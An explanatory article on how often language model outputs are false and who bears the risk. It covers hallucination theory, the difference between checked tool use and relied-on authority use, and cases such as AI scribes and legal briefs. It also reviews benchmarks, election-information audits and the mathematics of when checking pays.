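# Responsibility for the accuracy of language model outputs: tools that are checked and answers that are relied on

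## Using a language model as a tool and using it as an authority

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. These models power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, coding assistants, and many of the summaries above web search results. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion. The text these models write is fluent and often right, but some of it is false, and the false parts read just like the true ones. "Hallucination" is the usual word for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

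Four parties have a stake in whether anyone catches such a statement. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer puts the model into a product or service. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, while an airline that adds a chatbot to its website is usually only a deployer. The user prompts the model or reads its answer. A third party is someone who did not use the model but is described or affected by its output, such as a patient whose doctor uses software to write up their visit.

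### Why likely text can be false

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. This procedure doesn't measure truth. The model often produces true statements because people often write them, and it produces popular errors for the same reason. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that where the training text offers no answer, the most probable continuation "is still a fluent and confident-looking answer".

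Falsehoods would appear even if the training text contained no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by tying writing to an easier task, sorting valid statements from wrong ones. Any model can do the sorting: count as valid whatever it gives more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly, by at least this much:

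$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> ("is it valid") is the share of statements it sorts wrongly when half are valid and half are random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements for each wrong one, and δ measures miscalibration, which training tends to make small. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot sort right dates from wrong ones for birthdays it never saw. Each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the subtracted terms barely lower the bound. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just finished this stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but the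 tests developers compete on tend to reward guessing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives an earlier form of the argument, finds no such statistical pressure for arithmetic or for facts that recur in the training text, such as the titles of books. Errors also have causes other than missing knowledge. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied open models of up to 14 billion parameters. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could decode the start of the right answer from the model's intermediate states, although the model selected something else.

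### What stands between the output and its consequence

The harm a false statement does depends on what happens to the text next. In tool use, the output is checked by another process or person, or against another source, before anyone acts on it. In authority use, people act on the output or take it as true without such a check. The checker is whatever accepts or rejects the output, such as a compiler, a comparison with a source, a person or another model.

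The same language model can be a tool or an authority, depending on how a person uses each answer. Someone might ask ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula and test it on a few rows whose total they already know, then ask in the same conversation whether an expense is tax-deductible and file their taxes based on the answer without checking it. They used the model as a tool for the formula and as an authority on the tax question. A notice under the chat window advising users to verify answers does not change this unless the user follows it.

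*ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, an essay from the week after the chatbot's release, presented a version of this idea. It argued that such models were already useful where users can easily check the answer, as in debugging, where truth is irrelevant, as in fiction, and in translation, where the training text itself contains a source of truth. It argued against using the chatbot for health questions or education, because readers cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one unless they already know the subject.

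Usage figures give only limited evidence of how often people use language models as tools and how often as authorities. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations, classed 49% of messages as "asking" for information or advice, 40% as "doing", where the model produces a piece of work, and 11% as neither. These categories record what people wanted from the model, but not whether they checked its output. A person can ask for a lead and then look it up, which is tool use, or have a letter drafted and send it unread, which is authority use. OpenAI's 2026 figures show that asking remains the largest category outside work, where users are presumably also least likely to have a colleague or a test suite to catch a mistake.

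### The zero-shot translator proposal

In *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed that scientists stop treating language models as stores of knowledge. Scientists would instead supply facts they already trust and ask the model to change their form, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, data into code that draws a graph, or technical prose into plain language. "Translator" covers all such conversions. "Zero-shot" means that the developer did not train the model specifically for the material and target form the user chooses.

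Their example concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. In October 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise it, and the summary claimed that processing personal data requires explicit consent. Consent is only one of several legal bases. They then supplied a list of facts adapted from the UK regulator's guidance and asked for a summary of that, and the new summary got the point right. This single pair of prompts to a long-superseded model only illustrates the argument, which does not depend on it. A user who supplied the facts can check the output against them and identify anything the model added, whereas an answer from the model's memory comes without a source document to check.

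This rule differs slightly from the distinction between tool use and authority use. Mittelstadt and colleagues care where the facts came from, while the other distinction depends on whether anyone checked the result. *Making ChatGPT Useful* recommends tasks whose solutions are "hard to find, easy to verify, and easy to fix", such as asking which library for the programming language Rust does a certain kind of testing. This treats the model as a store of knowledge, but it is harmless because the user can quickly check the answer on the library's own page. Supplying the source makes a check possible and fairly easy, but a summary of vetted facts is still authority use if nobody checks it against those facts.

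Somebody should check the converted text against its source, because conversion introduces its own errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that their method is no "silver bullet", but they also write that it "can ensure LLMs tell the truth", a stronger claim than that concession allows. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by three models and found that unsupported claims were the main failure in all three. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that summaries written by people still have an advantage in faithfulness. Omissions are harder to find than additions, because a reader can find additions by checking each claim in the summary but has to go through the whole source to find what was left out. A faithful conversion also repeats any mistakes in the source.

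The other difficulty is that many chatbots now search the web, write an answer from the pages they find and attach links. This is conversion of source material, except that the model picked the material and nobody vetted it. The links supply part of what Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed, since they had asked developers to include sources by default. A reader who opens the links and checks the answer against them is using the model as a tool, while one who doesn't is relying on the model's choice of pages as well as its summary. Models that search still make errors. Kalai and colleagues' analysis covers such models, and Willison (2026) quotes a commentary on a German ruling over errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results.

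### Four cases

When a programmer asks a model for code, the first check can come from a compiler or interpreter, the software that translates or runs code, before the program reaches anyone else. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that this gives programmers a form of fact checking without extra effort, because a call to a function that does not exist produces an error when the code runs. Some products run the code themselves and return the error to the model for correction, but there is no equivalent check for prose. Code that runs can still compute the wrong thing, so Willison says the programmer must also try it out and look at what it does.

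Package names show how narrow the automatic test can be. Packages are ready-made components that programmers download by name from public registries. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming prompts each, and found that 3.6 to 5.0% of the package references in their answers were to packages that did not exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer tries something else. But if an attacker has registered the invented name and put malicious code under it, the installation succeeds and the code runs. The test itself then causes the harm, so a useful check has to happen before installation and look at who publishes the package and how long they have done so. This is rare so far. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and Churilov found one that someone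 had registered with malware after the experiment.

AI scribes convert a consultation between doctor and patient into a draft note for the patient's file. Before signing the note, the clinician can check it against memory, or against a transcript if there is one. After that, readers treat it as a record of what happened, and the patient, a third party, bears the consequences of a mistake. TechTarget reports a clinician's account of a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, from which the software inferred that she was a vegetarian.

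Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. The failure rate depended heavily on how strictly the reviewing models had to judge, ranging from 28% to 97% in a sample of the notes. Some errors are clear under any standard, such as the physical examinations that two of the three products wrote into notes of telephone calls.

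*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that evaluators had seen incorrect, invented or missing information in notes from most of the AI scribe vendors that the province approved. Critics told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the evaluation involved older systems. The auditor also found no requirement that users confirm they had checked the notes, CP24 (2026) reported, though the usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every one. According to CP24, the responsible minister answered that doctors make any final decisions on prescribing. Doctors do make those decisions, but the next doctor will base them partly on the note.

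It is hard for an observer to tell whether a physician who signed a draft note also checked it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians changed nothing in 143 of 960 drafts. They may have signed some of these without reading them, but many may have needed no changes, since physicians in the pilot had no concerns about 68% of the 356 drafts they formally assessed. Of the assessed drafts, 5.3% contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

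A legal brief is a written argument to a court that relies on earlier judgments. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab counts brief-writing as a translation task: the lawyer supplies summaries of the relevant cases and the client's facts, and the model turns them into a brief. The lawyer can then check the draft against the summaries. If the lawyer also asks the model to find the cases, the lawyer has to check the draft against a database of judgments before filing it. Opposing counsel and the judge can check the citations in the same databases, but only after the brief has been filed.

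It takes a minute to check that a cited case exists, but checking that it supports the sentence citing it requires reading the judgment. The quick check won't catch a real case that decided something else, just as checking that a software package installs won't reveal that it is malicious.

**An airline's customer chatbot.** In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024). This was shortly before ChatGPT's release, and the chatbot may not have run on a large language model, but companies now build similar customer chatbots on such models.

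Moffatt could have checked before paying, since the answer pointed to the airline's page on bereavement travel, as Hong and Foster note. But people ask a company's chatbot to avoid searching its policy pages, and the tribunal, which ruled for Moffatt, did not expect a consumer to double-check one part of a website against another. Air Canada was better able to check because it wrote the policy. It could have tested the chatbot on fare questions before releasing it to customers, or restricted such answers to approved text. No one at the airline reviewed the chatbot's answers before customers paid. Moffatt learned the actual rule from Air Canada's employees after he had bought the ticket.

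## How often current models are wrong

The risk of acting on an unchecked answer, as Moffatt did, is roughly the chance that the answer is wrong. Published error rates for recent models range from under 5% to well over 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what testers counted as an error and what they divided the count by, and a single test can produce both a low and a high error rate for the same model.

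### Recall without search

The most direct way to find out what a model knows is to ask it for facts without letting it look them up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, built at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It aimed for questions that only an expert could answer and that had short, exact answers. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

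A second model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct because it is not precise enough, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

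The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. It yields three main measures. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Accuracy and the net score cover all the questions. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

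Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so out of every 100 questions Fable gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, and on the other 9 it gives a partial answer or none. Its hallucination rate is about 12 in 21, or 57%, though because the published scores are rounded, it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Someone who has just received an answer from the model would want to know the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is about 12 in 91, or 13%.

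Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it answers fewer questions correctly. Fable, at various settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, Carbon therefore gets at most about two-thirds of all questions right and no more than about 4% wrong, and it leaves roughly a third or more without a full answer.

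The most accurate model doesn't necessarily have the lowest hallucination rate, because the rate depends on what a model does when it lacks the answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Very small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest. Jackson and colleagues also found a gap between accuracy and hallucination rate a year earlier. In their results, OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 26%.

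Whether a user should prefer the better-informed model or the more cautious one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a hypothetical cautious model gets 60 questions right and 2 wrong, and declines 38. Fable gives 19 more right answers than this model and 10 more wrong ones. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so Fable leads by 67 to 58. If a wrong answer did more than 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the cautious model would be the better choice. In tool use with a quick check, a wrong answer wastes only the time it takes to reject it, so the extra knowledge is worth having. In authority use, the user bears all the harm from the mistake, and for a drug dose or a filing deadline that could be many times the value of a right answer.

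Models have improved quickly on this test. In late 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing those scores directly with the current ones, because it has dropped the questions that had become too easy and replaced others. But most models score lower on the new set, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the progress.

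The test's results are only a limited guide to ordinary use because the models cannot search, while many consumer products can. The prompt also encourages the models to abstain, and few users think to add that to their own prompts.

### Easy tasks, repeated

Artificial Analysis asks a model each question only once. But models choose tokens partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on tasks that most people would find easy. In one task, the model is shown a photograph of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

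The test, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 544 such prompts, some with images and some in text alone, grouped into families of four closely related variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models from leading developers on them and scored the results in several ways. The usual score is the share of single attempts that succeed. A more generous score gives credit for a family if the model succeeds at least once, and a stricter one gives credit only if the model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

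The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five succeeded at least once on every family. Their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the generous and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so the weaker models could do most of the tasks, but not consistently.

Some drop of this kind follows from arithmetic. If failures were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and twenty in a row right 54% of the time. Real failures cluster on particular prompts, so these numbers only show the direction of the effect. This effect is why a single-attempt score that looks nearly perfect can be too low for a company that wants software to handle thousands of routine cases unsupervised.

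Which score matters depends on whether there is a checker. Succeeding at least once in several attempts is useful only if something can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with good tests can run the model four times and keep a version that passes, so the generous score applies. The single-attempt score applies to a user who reads one answer and acts on it, though the strict score is more useful to someone who does this every day. People are probably also least inclined to check easy tasks.

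Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer before answering helped considerably with text and symbols but much less with images. A user who photographs a form or chart therefore has less reason to trust the answer than one who pastes in the text.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues searched for tasks that models still get wrong and left out the far larger number that they no longer do. Each family started from a prompt that at least one of five models available in spring 2026 had got wrong in four attempts, and reviewers kept only those on which a failure would look absurd.

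### Long conversations with citations

Most people ask chatbots open questions, get several paragraphs back and then ask about those. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure errors in this setting. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt requires the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

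Another model grades the answers using web search. For the legal, research and medical questions, it picks out individual claims and looks for the source cited for each one, opening the full document where it can. It then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. So a true statement counts against the model if the cited source doesn't contain it. Programming answers rarely carry citations, so the grader marks a whole answer as a hallucination if it installs or imports something that doesn't exist, calls a function that doesn't exist, or calls a function with made-up arguments.

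The table gives the rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Domain | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
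| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search cut the average error rate substantially for both models, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal cases, as Opus 4.5 did on coding. Search mostly solved the problem of invented sources. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, more than half of GPT-5.2's claims on these questions, and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's, included content that the cited source did not support. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. They could tell that a paper existed and what it was about, but filled in the details without reading it.

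Errors also carry over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared later. In the domains that required citations, the hallucination rate rose with each turn. Fan and colleagues think the model builds on its own earlier mistakes, because the text it continues includes the whole conversation so far. In programming, the rate fell with each turn, apparently because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

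In a separate experiment with short questions, the models often declined to answer when asked about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had made up. They were much more likely to give a wrong answer about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure titles appear in the training text just enough for a model to guess, while made-up titles don't appear at all. This could help explain how a model with as much factual knowledge as Fable can have a high hallucination rate on Omniscience, since the questions it misses may mostly be about subjects that its training text covers only a little.

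HalluHard's judge matched the consensus of two human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a reference was right, but on only 87.9% of decisions about whether the content was supported. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about content. That comparison covered about 120 claims, all from research questions. With that much disagreement, a reported rate near 30% could be several points off. The models tested also date from late 2025. GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without extended reasoning, down from 71.8% for GPT-5 a few months earlier, so the models of late 2026 probably do better than any in the table.

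### Audits of consumer assistants

Benchmarks usually test a model on its own, but the public uses it in a product to which the deployer may have added web search, standing instructions and filters. The deployer can change any of these without notice. Auditors therefore put questions to the products themselves and have people or software grade the answers.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults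 were mostly outdated rules or figures given as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied in all four nations. Such answers may be accurate for another time or place but wrong for the person who asked. A few answers also changed materially from one day to the next, which a one-off audit would have missed.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits. In one, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the firm Dewey Digital ask seven AI products about voting and candidates in 63 close races, using the wording of popular Google searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter,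 for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Across all question types, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

Accuracy varied more between products than between questions. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. In three states the researchers also asked in Spanish, and 32% of the responses to the Spanish questions were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't mislead anyone, but an audit that reported only false statements would not show this difference in service.

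NPR, the American public radio network, reported the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), and the companies replied. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its API, the interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. Even if Anthropic is right, the result matters to deployers, who build their own products on that interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. OpenAI said "the experiment described" did not represent how voters use ChatGPT, but it seems to have meant a different test, in which NPR pressed five chatbots to suggest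 candidates and four eventually did.

Anthropic was also changing the product while the researchers were testing it. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported in mid-October that Claude would start using a database of voting information kept by the nonprofit Democracy Works. The October error rate may therefore apply to a version of Claude that voters were no longer using by election day.

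Other audits of election answers reported quite different headline figures, largely because they counted different things. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were just incomplete or unclear. Of all answers, 6% were inaccurate and another 6% outdated, so 12% could seriously mislead a voter. ISD chose states where election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its questions were probably harder than average.

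Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that 90% of them failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is a poor measure of factual accuracy, because a correct answer fails if the assessors dislike its sources.

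None of these audits measured whether people would be better informed without the chatbot. For a person deciding whether to use one, the error rate of the likely alternative matters as much as the chatbot's own. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did use search engines as a comparison. Chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and an educator whom NPR interviewed said that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class got such questions right with an ordinary search engine.

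### Applying a published rate to a particular use

The choice of questions alone can greatly change a model's measured hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 family reached a rate of around 1% without web search on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%. They designed HalluHard to be hard, as Artificial Analysis did with Omniscience, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare models. The resulting rates are useful for ranking models and tracking progress, but they are poor estimates of how often a typical answer is wrong because the questions aren't a random sample of what people ask.

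Even the ranking of models may not carry over from one test to another. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on recall of expert facts, while Claude had the highest error rate of those Gardner gives for voting questions. The two tests may have used different Claude models. But the results don't contradict each other, because Omniscience tests settled facts in specialist fields, while a voter needs this year's deadline for one state, which a model can get wrong by finding last year's page.

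Rates per claim and rates per answer also differ by a large factor. Outside programming, HalluHard counts claims, while the election audits count answers. If each claim had a 30% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims would have no unsupported claims only 17% of the time. For a longer answer the chance would be lower still, even if the model were just as reliable on each claim. In an audit that counts answers, one wrong date among ten correct statements makes the whole answer an error, even if the date is incidental.

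Most of the figures don't show how serious the errors are, but the election test reports both the share of answers with something wrong (13.9%) and the share that could cause someone to lose their vote (5.9%). The same distinction would matter in a hospital or a law firm, where a misspelt name and a wrong dose are both errors. No public benchmark can show which mistakes a given organisation could tolerate.

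A deployer that wants to know its error rate has to measure it by having someone competent check a random sample of answers from its own product. Small samples give less assurance than they seem to. If a clinic checked 100 notes from its AI scribe and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 100 would contain no errors. At 10,000 notes a year, that would be 300 notes with an error. The clinic would also have to repeat the check whenever the vendor changed the model.

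## How much error a check removes, and when checking pays

A clinic that knows how often its AI scribe makes mistakes still has to work out how many remain in the notes its doctors have checked. That depends on the checker as well as the model. Suppose an output is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right outputs at rate s and wrong ones at rate f, the false-accept rate. Of all outputs, a share ps is right and gets accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and gets accepted. The residual error rate, the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong, is therefore

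$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{(1-p)f}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, 900 of every 1,000 outputs are right and 100 are wrong. A checker that accepts 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones passes 855 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, so about 1.2% of what it accepts is wrong. If a careless checker accepts the same share of right outputs but 70% of wrong ones, about 7.6% of what it accepts is wrong, which is not much better than the 10% without a check. Researchers can measure a person's false-accept rate by planting errors and counting how many the person accepts.

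The table gives residual error rates for other values, with s fixed at 0.95.

| Model is right | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 42% |
| 1% | 51% | 91% | 99% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can fail badly on hard ones. A checker with f = 0.01 accepts 1% of wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, almost everything this checker accepts is correct. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of what it accepts is wrong, even if it never rejects a right answer (s = 1).

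Success rates that low do occur on open research problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI system that screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. Experts evaluated the results and classed 13 conjectures as addressed, eight of them because a solution already existed in the literature. If the system had proposed one solution per conjecture and the experts had accepted 1% of the wrong ones, they would have accepted about seven false solutions in addition to the 13.

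### Retrying until something passes

The obvious remedy for a low p is to generate many answers and keep one that the checker accepts. But each new attempt has the same chance of fooling the checker as the last. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. If a = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts a single attempt, then after N attempts

$$P(\text{a right answer is submitted}) = \frac{ps}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^N\right]$$

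More attempts bring the bracket closer to 1 but don't change ps/a, which is one minus the residual error rate. With p = 0.01, s = 1 and f = 0.01, a hundred attempts give a 44% chance of submitting a right answer, a 43% chance of submitting a wrong one and a 13% chance of submitting nothing. With unlimited attempts, the chances of submitting a right answer and a wrong one are each about 50%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on programming problems. They used each problem's standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide whether the accepted programs were correct. One incorrect program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers. For several weaker models, even infinitely many attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o,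 the strongest model in the comparison.

In practice, false accepts also become more common with each retry, because problems differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go to problems where it is usually wrong. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that if computing is free but a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. If wrong programs were harmful enough, the best number was zero. These were 2024 models, and newer ones solve far more of the problems, but the ceiling applies to any model unless its checker never accepts a wrong answer (f is zero), as with a proof checker.

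The false-accept rate also depends on the model being checked. On the same kind of programming test, Iyengar found that it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler. The stronger model can still be the safer choice. With s = 1, a model that is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5% leaves a residual error rate of 12%, while one that is right 90% of the time and has an f of 31% leaves 3.3%. But a deployer has to measure f again whenever it changes models.

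A check can also do harm by rejecting right answers, especially when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixes reported software faults and a language model that judged its fixes. With one attempt per fault, discarding the fixes that the judge rated below 0.5 lowered the share of faults resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Errors in long documents

If a document makes 50 independent claims, each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. With 200 claims it is 13%. For 95% of 50-claim documents to be free of errors, each claim would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

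Real errors are not independent, and published figures suggest that assuming they are can greatly overstate how many responses contain one. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. Responses averaged roughly nine claims, so independent errors would have affected about 70% of them. The gap is partly because the 22% counts only major errors, but errors probably also cluster in particular responses. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.2. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of its claims were wrong and that about seven times that share of its responses, 5.8%, had a major error.

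Longer answers can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. According to the newsletter karozieminski, accuracy in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 improved by about 23% for individual claims but only 3% for whole answers, because the model put more claims into each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which measures errors per claim and per response, reports a larger gain, with factual error rates roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts.

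Few people check every claim in a long document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much a spot check shows. If n claims include w wrong ones and a reviewer checks b of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong claim is

$$\binom{n-w}{b}\Big/\binom{n}{b}$$

If two claims in a ten-claim document are wrong, a reviewer who checks five claims misses both errors 22% of the time. If the document has 80 claims and two are wrong, the reviewer misses both 88% of the time. If half of all such documents are free of errors and the other half contain two, passing the spot check raises the probability that an 80-claim document is clean only from 50% to 53%, compared with 82% for a ten-claim document. To reach 80%, the reviewer would have to check 40 of the 80 claims.

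These calculations assume that the reviewer picks claims at random and never misjudges one. A reviewer who knows which claims models tend to get wrong, or which would matter if wrong, can do better by checking those first. But longer documents still need more checking, so asking a model for a shorter report is one way to make the report more reliable.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the checker catches it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). If an error that gets through costs L, the check pays when

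$$(1-p)(1-f)L > \text{cost of the check}$$

Suppose the loss from an error, L, is $1,000 and the checker catches 90% of errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, it is worth paying up to $90 to check each output. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is $9. For a checker who costs $90 an hour, those limits allow an hour and six minutes per output, respectively. The limit also rises in proportion to L, so if an error costs $100,000, it is worth paying up to $900 per check even for the more accurate model.

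This condition leaves out the cost of redoing good work that the checker wrongly rejects. With s = 0.95 and a cost of $20 to redo an output, that cost is about $1 per output for either model. This is minor when the check is worth $90, but it is a ninth of the benefit when the check is worth $9.

People can also decide how long to spend on a check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time, but more and more slowly. In the example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. A sensible worker would spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts were wrong, and less than a minute if 1% were.

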